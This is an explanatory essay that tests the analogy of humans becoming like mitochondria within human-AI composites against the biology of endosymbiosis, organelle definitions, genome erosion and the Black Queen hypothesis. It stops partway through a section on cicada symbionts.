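# Endosymbiosis and obligate mutualism as analogies for human-AI integration

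## What does it mean to say that humans could become like mitochondria?

Mitochondria are small compartments inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi that supply most of those cells' energy. They descend from free-living bacteria. A little over two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another microbe, and its descendants eventually became unable to live anywhere else. Biologists call the larger partner the host and the resident an endosymbiont. Once the resident has become a working part of the cell, as mitochondria have, they call it an organelle.

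In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier argued that as people and AI systems rely on each other more heavily, the two could become one "integrated evolutionary individual". People would be parts of this composite, which natural selection would favour or eliminate as a whole. The opinion article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). A news brief from the Santa Fe Institute, to which Hochberg belongs, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes humans as possible "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity". In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey wrote that humans could find themselves, like the mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate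 role".

The AI that Rainey and Hochberg imagine spreads across the world's networks, advises people, mediates between them, learns from them and gradually shapes what they do. It does not reproduce, though it probably rewrites some of its own code as conditions change. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), a blog post that reprints this passage, describes the idea as a shift from competition between cultures to competition between hybrids of cultures and AI. Elsewhere Rainey considers smaller units, such as a person with a personal device or a company with its software. Any of these can be called a "human–AI composite."

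### The biology behind the comparison

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains that natural selection requires a population of individuals that differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. If some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, those that increase the number spread over the generations. Biologists use "fitness" to mean expected success in leaving descendants, which is not a measure of welfare. Few people would want a broiler chicken's life, yet chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people breed them to eat.

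Anything that meets these conditions can evolve, whether or not it is a single body. Rainey's example is the honeybee colony. Colonies differ, they found daughter colonies, and the daughters resemble their parents because the whole colony comes from one queen's line. Selection therefore acts on colonies, on bees, and on the cells inside each bee. Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. For example, a mutant cell that ignores the signal to stop dividing leaves more copies of itself for a while, but the resulting tumour harms the animal.

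Symbiosis is a close association between different organisms living together. According to *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, microbial symbioses can benefit the partners, harm them or leave them much as they were. A parasite gains at its host's expense, while partners in a mutualism do better together than apart. A relationship can change from one to the other. The ancestor of mitochondria may have entered its host as prey that the host didn't digest, or as an infection that the host survived.

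How much the partners need each other is a separate matter. An obligate partner cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and a facultative partner can. Often only one partner needs the other, as a tapeworm needs its host.

Mitochondria and the cells that contain them now cannot survive without each other. There is little dispute that mitochondria descend from a bacterium, one belonging to a group called the alphaproteobacteria. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, call this bacterial origin "indisputable". The host's identity is still debated, but it was most likely an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a different branch of life. The union of the two produced the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus and is the ancestor of all animals, plants and fungi. In a rival model, a bacterium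 first engulfed the archaeon and the ancestor of mitochondria arrived later, which would explain why eukaryotic membranes consist of bacterial-type fats.

The order of events has been contentious too. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) dated gene duplications, which give a lineage spare copies of genes that can take on new functions. They built 135 gene trees, 95 of archaeal and 40 of bacterial ancestry, and dated them with a molecular clock calibrated against fossils. By their estimate, the partnership was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and 85% of the duplicated archaeal genes had become established before it began. The host already had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and a nucleus. The individual dates have margins of error of hundreds of millions of years, and other groups may well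 contest the sequence. The sequence matters for the comparison because Rainey describes the merger as a division of roles, in which the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus and the bacterium to the mitochondrion. If Kay and colleagues are right, the host had its nucleus before the bacterium arrived, and the partners were unequal from the start.

Biologists count the origin of the eukaryotic cell among a handful of transitions in individuality, in which entities that used to reproduce on their own became parts of a larger unit and selection began to act on that unit as a whole. In other transitions, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into multicellular bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, define such a transition as one in which the parts join a new reproducing collective and lose the capacity to reproduce independently.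 A liver cell still divides, but its genes can reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

Biologists call a transition fraternal when the parts are close relatives, as the cells of a body are, and egalitarian when unlike partners merge, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. A merger of people and AI would be egalitarian in this sense, which does not imply equal power. Partners in an egalitarian transition start as separate lineages with separate interests. For the merger to succeed, those interests must align, and the partners must acquire a way of passing themselves on together.

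### From the fig wasp to the organelle

Thinkers compared human society to an organism long before anyone compared people to organelles. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer built much of his sociology on the idea, as described in *Human societal development*, and since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that society is going through a transition in individuality. The classic early text on partnership between humans and machines is Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960).

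J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and a founder of interactive computing, opens "Man-Computer Symbiosis" with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree, because its larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. Licklider hoped human brains and computers would become as closely tied. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. A fast machine could do all that, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

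Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other arrangements. In older machinery, the mechanical part merely extended a person's arm or eye. In some of the big computer systems of his day, human operators mainly did the work that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and denied that they were symbioses. He also expected the real partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps ten years or perhaps five hundred, until machines outdid the brain at most of its work.

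A fig tree and its wasp never merge, however, and each makes its own offspring. The biologist Lynn Margulis described a more drastic form of symbiosis than Licklider's, in which two organisms become one. Her *Origin of Eukaryotic Cells* (1970) argued that mitochondria had once been free-living bacteria. This was controversial at first, but comparisons of ribosomal RNA, a molecule common to all cells, later confirmed their bacterial ancestry, as *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* recounts. The broader view she came to hold, that symbiosis is a general source of new kinds of organism, has won far less acceptance.

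In 2013 Joan Slonczewski, a microbiologist and science fiction writer, wrote "Suppose we're becoming the mitochondria of our machines" in *Mitochondrial Singularity*, a post on the blog Ultraphyte. Slonczewski notes that the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria had some 4,000 genes, while a human mitochondrion has 37. About 1,500 of the missing genes survive in the cell's nucleus. Copies of them had ended up there, and the originals decayed through mutation. Slonczewski calls this outsourcing and compares it to humans using clothes in place of fur, writing in place of memory, and phones in place of the ability to hold a seven-digit number in mind. The post ends with a question about what essential thing people would go on contributing. It is an essay that argues by analogy, and Slonczewski grants that people still switch the machines on and off, and that so far the machines extend people more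 than they replace them.

Rainey's March 2023 paper turned the comparison into a proposal in evolutionary theory. It claims that transitions uniting humans with AI devices are "imminently realizable", provided that children inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use. The paper appeared in a journal issue on human evolutionary transitions. The editors' introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, placed it in a line of enquiry that they described as more speculative than the rest. Rainey's tone has since grown more careful. In the 2026 paper, he sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognise a merger, and his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, stresses in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) that he does not predict one.

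### Three claims in one

To say that humans could become like mitochondria is to claim that people will come to depend on AI, that selection will act on people and AI as one unit, and that people will be the subordinate part of that unit. Any of these claims could turn out true while the others are false.

Dependence, meaning what one partner would lose if the other disappeared now, is the easiest claim to believe but the weakest evidence of a merger. Figs and fig wasps depend on each other completely but remain separate organisms. Rainey himself considers language an essential component of human thinking and collective life, but holds that it has produced no new evolutionary individual. Writers often offer dependence as evidence that a merger has begun. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists people's reliance on AI for memory,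 decisions and coordination among the mechanisms "already visible".

In Rainey's 2023 theory, AI devices need people from the outset, while people can manage without the devices until selection on the pair, over generations, makes them dependent. In the PNAS article, growing interdependence comes first and leads to joint selection. The two processes could reinforce each other. But if the order in the 2023 theory is right, we can infer very little about whether a transition is under way from the fact that many people now rely on AI.

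The second claim requires a population of composites that differ, reproduce and pass on their make-up. If a single AI system were integrated with all of humanity, there would be only one composite, so selection could not favour one over another. Rainey (2026) accordingly places AI that persists without reproducing "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality", but allows that it could change how selection acts on people. A unit of selection also would not have to be a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) treats what further organisation a composite would need to count as a cognitive individual as a separate question.

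Humans can be subordinate to machines without any evolution. The operators of Licklider's "humanly extended machines" served the system during working hours, then went home and raised their own children. Conversely, joint selection does not determine which partner governs. Every part loses autonomy in an evolutionary transition, and the host's genes, like the mitochondria, cannot live alone. Rainey claims only that evolutionary theory does not guarantee control to the lineage that started the process. This implies that human subordination is possible, but not how likely it is.

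In the Max Planck Institute's 2025 account, Hochberg offers some reassurance, saying that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" yet gave rise to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But complexity and stability are properties of the whole, and neither they nor fitness shows whether the parts fared well.

### How to test the analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided an analogy into a positive part, the properties that two things share, a negative part, the properties known to differ, and a neutral part, the properties we don't yet know to be shared or different. When gas molecules are compared to billiard balls, for example, motion and collision belong to the positive part and color belongs to the negative part.

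Some properties matter far more to the analogy than others. Phones have no DNA, and people have no cell membranes to pass through, but neither difference settles whether the analogy holds. To test it, we can identify what caused mitochondria to become integrated into their host cells, then check whether anything plays the same role between people and AI.

Slonczewski gives the example of people who no longer memorise telephone numbers. Mitochondria lost genes permanently because a copy of a gene settled in the nucleus, mutations ruined the original, and every later generation inherited the loss. Someone who no longer memorises numbers has only stopped practising. Her children are born with the same capacity as their great-grandparents, and a month without a phone would restore much of her skill. The biology therefore gives no reason to expect the human loss to last. It might last for another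 reason, for instance if nobody left in a profession could teach the skill, and the comparison would then be stronger.

The same procedure can also support the analogy. A parent passing an AI system to a child transfers no genes, but the inheritance needed for natural selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents. Copied files could in principle meet that requirement as well as copied genes do, so the absence of AI from human eggs and sperm is not an objection to Rainey. A critic would have to show that parents do not hand on their AI systems, that the copies change too quickly for children's systems to resemble their parents', or that which system people have does not affect how many children they have.

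## When does a resident microbe stop being an organism and become an organelle?

Comparing people to mitochondria depends on what an organelle is, and biologists disagree about when a resident microbe becomes one. *What's in a name?* (Gruber, 2019) recounts that biologists coined the word for small structures visible inside cells, before they knew that any of these had once been bacteria. Mitochondria and chloroplasts, where plants carry out photosynthesis, kept the name. Researchers have since found bacteria living inside insects, amoebae and algae at nearly every degree of dependence, and have proposed several tests for which of them are still organisms.

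### The proposed tests

The simplest test for an organelle, that it and its host cannot live apart, is too broad. Mitochondria meet it, but so do many bacteria that few biologists would call organelles. The cell biologist Peter Sitte, whose work Gruber discusses, concluded that neither an obligate partnership, nor life inside a cell, nor a long history of evolving together is enough by itself.

Another candidate is genome size. Resident microbes that pass from parent to offspring tend to lose genes, partly because the host supplies what those genes used to provide. Reyes-Prieto and colleagues coined the word "symbionelle" for insect bacteria whose genomes have shrunk below the theoretical minimum for a cell living alone in a rich broth. But a small genome cannot settle the matter either. *Nardonella*, a weevil bacterium that biologists usually class as an endosymbiont, has between 196 and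 231 protein-coding genes, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024). The chloroplast of the red alga *Porphyridium purpureum*, an organelle by common consent, has 224, according to a table in *Organellar Evolution* (Oborník, 2022).

In 1985 Thomas Cavalier-Smith and J. J. Lee proposed that an endosymbiont becomes an organelle when some of its genes have moved to the host's nucleus and the proteins made from those genes are imported into the endosymbiont. Most biologists came to accept this definition, but later discoveries have shown that gene transfer and protein import do not always occur together.

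Patrick Keeling and John Archibald widened the definition in 2008 to consider three kinds of integration. Genetic integration depends on how many genes the resident has lost and how many host-made proteins it receives. Cellular integration depends on whether the resident divides in step with the host and reaches every daughter cell. Metabolic integration depends on whether the chemistry of each partner completes the other's. Keeling and Archibald treated all three as matters of degree and predicted that the line between endosymbionts and organelles would "never be completely unambiguous".

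### How a gene reaches the nucleus and its protein comes back

Gene transfer begins by accident when, as Oborník notes, a host cell sometimes breaks down one of its chloroplasts and the contents spill into the surrounding fluid. The contents include messenger RNA, which cells use as a template for making proteins. An enzyme can copy this RNA back into DNA, which may then become part of a chromosome in the nucleus. Pieces of the chloroplast's own DNA can also end up there.

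The resident has lost nothing at this point, because other members of its population still carry the gene. The new copy is probably useless at first, since a bacterial gene lacks the control sequences that the host's machinery needs to read it, but some copies acquire them. *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle* (Nakayama and Archibald, 2012) reports that researchers had found 33 nuclear genes from a photosynthetic resident in the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* and a close relative. These genes had evidently been in the nucleus for a long time, because their chemical composition had come to match that of the nuclear genes around them. Some also contained introns, which are typical of nuclear genes and which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein.

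Once the host has a working copy of the gene, it makes the protein outside the resident, and the protein has to be brought in. Proteins bound for mitochondria carry a short sequence at the front, called a transit peptide, that serves as an address label. Helper proteins in the cell fluid recognise the label and bring the protein to receptors on the mitochondrion's outer membrane. These receptors are part of the TOM complex, a group of proteins that passes the new protein through a channel. Another complex, TIM23, then moves the protein across the inner membrane or inserts it there. Some inner-membrane proteins go through a different complex, TIM22, instead.

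Once the host reliably supplies the protein, the resident's own copy of the gene can decay without immediate harm, and the resident then depends on the host for that protein.

Importing proteins is the hard part of becoming an organelle. Sørensen and colleagues explain that bacteria have machinery for exporting proteins through their membranes but cannot simply run it in reverse. The import machinery of mitochondria combines parts of bacterial origin with parts that appeared only in eukaryotes. This difficulty may help explain why organelles are so much rarer than endosymbionts.

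Gene transfer does not have to come first, or happen at all. Eva Nowack, who studies *Paulinella*, has argued that hosts begin sending proteins to their residents early on, as a means of control. Sørensen and colleagues suggest that one of the host's proteins could then happen to do the same job as a protein the resident makes. The resident's gene could decay, leaving the resident dependent on the host's version. If a general import route then evolves, hundreds of other proteins can follow. In *Paulinella*, most of the imported proteins come from the host's own genes, and only a minority of mitochondrial proteins can be traced to the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor.

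Slonczewski's blog post described the mitochondrion as outsourcing its genes to the nucleus, which is right for some genes, but in many cases the host supplied a substitute of its own. The post's figure of 1,500 transferred genes looks closer to an estimate of all the nuclear genes that serve mitochondria, whatever their origin. By analogy, an AI system could replace a human skill without absorbing it from people, if it did the same job in another way while the human skill decayed.

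### Four residents compared

Human mitochondria are the standard example of a microbe that became an organelle. Their DNA is about 16,600 base pairs, or letters, long. Only 13 of their 37 genes specify proteins, and the rest specify RNA molecules that help build those 13. Genes in the nucleus specify more than a thousand other mitochondrial proteins.

*Paulinella chromatophora* is a freshwater amoeba that contains one or two photosynthetic bodies called chromatophores. They descend from a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic bacterium, that entered an amoeba 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the much older event that produced the chloroplasts of plants. The chromatophore has 867 protein-coding genes, compared with 3,346 in its closest known free-living relative. It can no longer make five amino acids and has lost one of the main pathways by which cells obtain energy.

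For years biologists disputed whether the chromatophore was an organelle. In 2012, Nowack and Arthur Grossman traced where the cell makes two proteins used in photosynthesis. They used different drugs to block the host's ribosomes, which make proteins, and the chromatophore's, and found that the host's ribosomes make both proteins. The two then join other proteins made inside the chromatophore. Gold-tagged antibodies showed one of them inside the chromatophore and also in the Golgi apparatus, the compartment from which cells send out many of their proteins. Nakayama and Archibald judged that this "effectively puts to rest" the doubts. *The Puzzle of Metabolite Exchange* (Oberleitner, Poschmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that later measurements detected about 200 imported proteins, and that a search for the address label among the amoeba's other genes raised the list to more than 400 candidates.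 About 70 genes had moved to the nucleus.

The nitroplast is the most recently reported case. Living things need nitrogen, but only certain bacteria and archaea can "fix" it, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia that cells can use. In *The Symbiosome* (2018), Coba de la Peña, Fedorova and colleagues wrote that no nitrogen-fixing organelle existed and discussed why. Six years later, *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (Coale and colleagues, 2024) reported one, the nitroplast. The single-celled alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* carries a cyanobacterium, UCYN-A, that divides in step with the alga's other organelles and imports proteins made by the alga. Jonathan Zehr, one of the researchers, adds in a UC Santa Cruz announcement (2024) that it grows in proportion to the cell, as mitochondria do.

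The team isolated UCYN-A and identified its proteins. More than 350 were encoded by genes in the alga's nucleus, and 62% of these shared a sequence at the tail end that probably directs them to UCYN-A. Mitochondrial proteins carry their equivalent sequence at the front. Several of the imported proteins do jobs for which UCYN-A has lost the genes, and one helps start production of every protein that UCYN-A makes for itself. Oliver Caspari, a molecular biologist quoted in Buehler's report for Science News, called protein import "the smoking gun".

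The fourth case is *Buchnera*, which lives in specialised aphid cells and makes amino acids that the insects need. Biologists still usually call it an endosymbiont.

| Resident | Genome (million base pairs) | Protein-coding genes | Genes moved to host nucleus | Host proteins imported | Can the host live without it? | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mitochondrion | 0.017 | 13 | Hundreds | More than 1,000 | No | Organelle |
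| *Paulinella* chromatophore | 1.0 | 867 | About 70 | About 200 detected, more than 400 likely | No | Organelle |
| Nitroplast (UCYN-A) | 1.4 | About 1,200 | None found | More than 350 | Yes, if fed nitrogen | Organelle since 2024 |
| *Buchnera* of the pea aphid | 0.64 | About 600 | None that work | One shown | No | Endosymbiont |

### Where the tests disagree

By genome size, *Buchnera* has a better claim to be an organelle than either the chromatophore or the nitroplast. Aphids also depend on *Buchnera* more than the alga depends on the nitroplast, which it can lose in the laboratory when researchers supply nitrogen compounds. Under the 1985 definition, the nitroplast would not qualify as an organelle because it has no transferred genes. Only protein import separates the three organelles from *Buchnera*. Age does not explain the difference, because all three of the younger partnerships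 are roughly 100 million years old.

The evidence on import is mixed, however. The protein survey that found no clear import into *Buchnera* identified only 1,940 of the aphid's 34,616 predicted proteins, so it could easily have missed imported ones. A later study using antibodies found one aphid protein, RlpA4, inside *Buchnera*. The aphid's gene for it came from a bacterium other than *Buchnera*. Nobody yet knows what the protein does there or how it crosses *Buchnera*'s membranes.

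Biologists still weigh the tests differently when classifying the nitroplast. *Living together*, a review of endosymbiosis in single-celled organisms, accepts it as a true organelle. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* uses the more cautious "organelle-like" and points to the absence of gene transfer. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* extends the label to related strains, which it describes as nitroplasts or as becoming nitroplasts. It argues that these strains lack the same genes as the confirmed nitroplast, so their hosts probably supply the same proteins. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than finding the proteins.

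Protein import alone can be a misleading test, both for microbes that are organelles and for those that aren't. Peas, clover and their relatives house nitrogen-fixing bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The barrel medic, a relative of clover, has about 700 small proteins that it uses on these bacteria, and some of the proteins stop the bacteria dividing and make them swell. But the bacteria have not come to need the plant. Each new plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil, where they can live alone, and no host protein has replaced a lost bacterial gene. Coba de la Peña and colleagues call the nodule compartments "temporary plant organelles", which describes how they work but stretches the meaning of "organelle".

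The opposite case is the dinotoms, algae that have each swallowed another alga, a diatom, which works as their chloroplast. According to Oborník, the diatom still has its own nucleus and mitochondria and apparently imports no proteins. Another group of diatoms, *Epithemia*, has nitrogen-fixing residents called diazoplasts that pass reliably from parent to offspring. Researchers have found only six host proteins concentrated in diazoplasts, compared with hundreds found in the nitroplast using similar methods. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) uses the diazoplast to question whether a stable union requires gene transfer and protein import.

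### A real boundary, or a label?

Gruber thinks there is a real boundary, which a resident crosses when it and its host no longer have separate evolutionary futures, and that biologists have been using the wrong criterion to find it. Corals and the photosynthetic algae in their cells still have separate futures, since one kind of alga can live in several kinds of coral and each partner breeds on its own. Mitochondria reach the next generation only when their host reproduces, and when a eukaryotic species splits in two, its mitochondria split with it. Gruber considers partners that can only evolve together to be one species, whatever mechanism binds them.

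This test is useful because it doesn't depend on any one molecular mechanism, and under it the chromatophore is an organelle. It works less well for bacteria that live in insects. Cereal weevils replaced their ancient *Nardonella* with a different bacterium about 20 million years ago, which suggests that even a very old symbiont can be replaced. Gruber sees the risk of replacement as a reason not to call such bacteria organelles, but he concedes that mitochondria and chloroplasts can be replaced too. The test is also hard to apply, because it requires showing that a resident microbe never exchanges genes independently of its host.

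Nowack counts a resident microbe as an organelle if it has lost genes and now needs imported proteins to survive and multiply, passes from parent to offspring, and benefits the host. In principle the protein criterion is sharp, and dependence on a single protein could meet it. *Buchnera* already meets the other two conditions, so it would count as an organelle if the imported protein RlpA4 proved essential, even though the bacterium itself had not changed.

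Oborník takes such cases as evidence of a continuum with no boundary, and sees "organelle" as a name inherited from history. Mitochondria themselves vary in how many genes they have. Those of the single-celled *Andalucia godoyi* have 67 protein-coding genes, the malaria parasite's have three, and some parasites' have no DNA at all. The eukaryote *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria completely.

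Oborník is right that the labels owe a lot to history and that integration comes in degrees, but one difference along the continuum is a difference in kind. Sørensen and colleagues distinguish residents that receive only nutrients and other small molecules from residents whose essential genes have been replaced by genes in the host's nucleus. A resident of the first kind could, in theory, live outside its host on the right diet, but the second could not survive on any diet because it lacks parts of the machinery that copies its DNA or builds its proteins. Biologists lack the measurements to say which kind many insect bacteria are, but that isn't evidence against the distinction.

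### What the tests would ask of a person

Heavy use of AI would meet none of these tests. Someone who consults an AI system about every decision might manage badly without it, but she would stay alive and could still have children. Advice and information are also more like nutrients than machinery, because she could get them from books, colleagues or a rival system. To resemble an organelle, she would have to lack some function necessary for life or reproduction that only the larger system could supply and regulate.

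Gruber's comparison with farming shows how demanding that requirement is. Today's human population could hardly feed itself without staple crops such as wheat, rice and potatoes, but there have always been people who thrived without one or another of them. Humanity depends on having crops but not on any particular crop, so Gruber does not regard people and their domesticated species as integrated the way cells and organelles are. The same reasoning applies to a society that needs AI but can choose among many systems.

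Some medical devices come closer. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and die without it. Some wear a pump whose software tracks their blood sugar and adjusts the dose, so a machine performs a function their bodies have lost. But they can go back to injecting themselves if the pump fails, and most of their children make their own insulin.

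## How do partners lose the ability to live alone?

Aphids need the amino acids that *Buchnera* makes because the plant sap they feed on contains very little of them. In return, as Hoff explains in *When Bacteria Lose a Single DNA Base, Aphids Suffer* (2007), the aphid gives the bacterium energy, carbon and shelter. Both partners gain from this exchange, but it is less clear why *Buchnera* can no longer live anywhere else, since a bacterium could trade amino acids for food and still keep the rest of its genes working.

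### How a genome erodes

*Buchnera* descends from a free-living bacterium, and many of that ancestor's genes have since decayed or disappeared, a process biologists call genome erosion. In *Heritable symbiosis*, Bennett and Moran (2015) attribute this erosion to how such bacteria live and how they pass to the next generation of hosts.

A free-living bacterium may make a nutrient it needs. If the gene for making it breaks in one cell, that cell grows badly or dies, and the broken gene disappears with it. Inside an insect that supplies the nutrient, a cell with the broken gene grows as well as any other, so natural selection no longer removes the mutation. Biologists call this relaxed selection. Eventually the gene stops working throughout the population, and the bacterium depends on the insect for the nutrient.

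This accounts for the loss of genes that have become useless, but *Buchnera* and similar bacteria also accumulate damage in genes they still need, because their populations are small. Free-living bacteria exist in such enormous numbers that slightly inefficient cells are nearly always outcompeted eventually. A mother insect passes only a small sample of her bacteria to each of her young. If most of the cells in that sample happen to carry a mildly harmful mutation, the offspring's whole bacterial population may come to carry it, even if the mother had many healthier cells. Biologists call such chance changes genetic drift, which can eventually fix a harmful mutation, meaning that every member of the population has it.

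Many free-living bacteria can replace a damaged gene with an intact copy taken up from other cells. *Buchnera* lives sealed inside aphid cells, and its genomes show no trace of gene exchange. When the cells with the fewest harmful mutations happen to die out, every survivor carries at least one more harmful mutation than they did, and the survivors cannot combine their intact genes to rebuild the lost version. Only a rare mutation that reverses the damage could restore it. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, because a ratchet turns in only one direction. According to *Extended genomes*, a review of symbiosis and evolution, the process may first leave a symbiont unable to move to another host species and may finally leave it unable to function at all.

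Two unusual cases support this explanation. Earthworms carry a bacterium called *Verminephrobacter* that both parents pass on, so bacteria from different families can meet and exchange DNA. Its genome has not shrunk, although the partnership is ancient. A stinkbug bacterium, *Ishikawaella*, lives outside its host's cells, but only mothers pass it on, and its genome has decayed. Genomes therefore seem to erode because the bacteria are isolated from other bacteria over many generations. Living inside a cell is not necessary for this erosion and is presumably not enough to cause it.

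The host's evolution speeds up the process. An insect that needs its bacteria suffers when they work badly, so selection favours insects that compensate. In mealybugs and psyllids, two groups of sap-feeding insects, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their outer envelope, and the insects' genomes now contain genes for that job. Once the host can do the work, more bacterial genes can decay with little harm, and the host has to compensate again. Bennett and Moran point out that disease-causing bacteria confined to hosts also lose genes, but far fewer, because hosts don't evolve to support them.

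### How small a genome can get

The smallest artificial genome that lets a bacterium grow on its own, in a rich medium, has about 531,000 base pairs. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) reported bacteria with less than a tenth of that. They sequenced DNA from 149 species of planthopper, sap-sucking insects that arose about 263 million years ago. Many planthoppers contain two ancient bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*. The *Vidania* genomes from two of the species have 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs, with 68 and 62 protein-coding genes of identified function. These are the smallest bacterial genomes known outside organelles.

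The common ancestor of today's *Vidania* strains could make seven amino acids. Two of these strains can now make only phenylalanine, which insects use to harden and darken their outer covering. Both have lost all the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to be built into proteins, so the host probably provides these enzymes. The two strains' genomes shrank independently, in planthopper lineages that separated about 263 million years ago, yet they ended up with nearly the same genes. Michalik and colleagues found no sign that any *Sulcia* or *Vidania* strain had ever gained a gene.

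Gene loss does not proceed at a constant rate, and some strains have lost less than 5% of the ancestral gene set. Michalik and colleagues argue that selection among the insects eventually halts the loss, because an insect whose bacteria fail at an essential task leaves fewer offspring. They suggest that loss starts again if the host acquires another microbe that does the same task, adopts a way of life that makes the task unnecessary, or acquires the gene itself. In four of the five lineages where *Vidania* lost the most genes, *Sulcia* had disappeared, and several had unusual diets or habitats, such as feeding on fungi when young or living in caves. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* also links the decay of the old partners to the arrival of a new one, *Tokpelaia*. Neither finding establishes whether a newcomer allowed the old bacteria to decay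 or their decay made room for the newcomer.

Other partnerships have changed little. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* compared a leafhopper's two bacteria with those of other leafhopper species and found the genes in the same order and the nutrient-making pathways intact. The ratchet is therefore a constant pressure that selection on the host can resist for very long periods.

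### Giving up a job that a neighbour does

A microbe can also become dependent without drift and without living inside a host. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic genus in the sea, has no good defence against hydrogen peroxide, and a few hours of sunlight can produce enough of it in sterile seawater to kill a pure culture. Most members of a related group, *Synechococcus*, have a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide, and the ancestor of *Prochlorococcus* probably had it too. Because the *Prochlorococcus* population is so large, drift is a poor explanation for the loss.

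Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) proposed in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* that *Prochlorococcus* benefited from losing the gene for an enzyme that destroys hydrogen peroxide. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so when other microbes destroy the peroxide inside their cells, more flows in and the surrounding water becomes safer. *Prochlorococcus* can therefore rely on them and save the iron that the enzyme would need. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid being left with the queen of spades. The queen stands for the gene, which some microbes must keep.

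Morris and colleagues compared the benefit, B, of losing a gene for peroxide removal with the harm, C. If an ancestral cell needs Q units of iron and a mutant without the gene needs q, then B = (Q − q)/Q. They estimated that *Prochlorococcus* saves about 0.2% of its iron, so B is about 0.002. The harm depends on how much peroxide the neighbours remove. K is the rate of peroxide removal that a cell needs to grow at full speed, and k is the rate its neighbours provide. If the cell cannot grow without any removal, and its growth rises in proportion to k, then C = (K − k)/K. The mutant spreads when B is greater than C, so the neighbours must provide more than 99.8% of the peroxide removal it needs to grow at full speed.

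When neighboring cells remove enough peroxide, a mutant that has lost the gene for removing it can spread even if the loss saves very little. Morris and colleagues calculated that the descendants of one such mutant, in a world population of 10²⁵ cells that double daily, would make up 99% of the population in less than 125 years. But if mutants replace too many of the cells that remove peroxide, its concentration rises until losing the gene is no longer an advantage. The community keeps the function, although most of its members may have lost it.

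Morris and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments that show how drift and advantage can each shrink a genome. In one, researchers reduced populations of *Salmonella* to a single cell every day, and the bacteria lost large amounts of DNA, which often harmed them. In the other, researchers transferred about five million *E. coli* cells to a new culture each day. These bacteria also lost DNA, but the same deletion arose independently in 12 lines and gave them an advantage of about 1% over their ancestor.

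The conditions for a Black Queen loss may be harder to meet than the ocean example suggests. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* followed single *E. coli* cells that had lost the ability to make an amino acid. Their neighbours leaked too little of it to support them well, and clusters of mutants used up what there was. The mutants outgrew normal cells only with added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold. A neighbour's ability to make a product is therefore not enough, because the dependent cell must also be able to get it easily and reliably.

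Dependence develops in both processes without one organism setting out to cause it. Erosion happens through disuse and bad luck, while a Black Queen loss immediately benefits the cell that loses the function. The microbes doing the work need not gain anything from being needed. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that even competitors of *Prochlorococcus* help to protect it. People could come to depend on AI in a similar way if each person stopped doing something that took effort because an AI system did it well, even if no AI or company wanted them dependent. The Black Queen hypothesis is the closer comparison, since people do drop tasks to save effort, whereas nothing in human learning obviously corresponds to a ratchet in a tiny, isolated population. Whether people are losing skills is a separate, empirical question.

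### One bacterium becomes several

Cicadas also have *Sulcia*, and many have a second bacterium, *Hodgkinia*, which makes the amino acids histidine and methionine and two vitamins. According to *Origin of an Alternative Genetic Code*, *Hodgkinia* probably infected an ancestor of the cicadas and has passed from mother to offspring ever since. Its genome typically has fewer than 150,000 base pairs.

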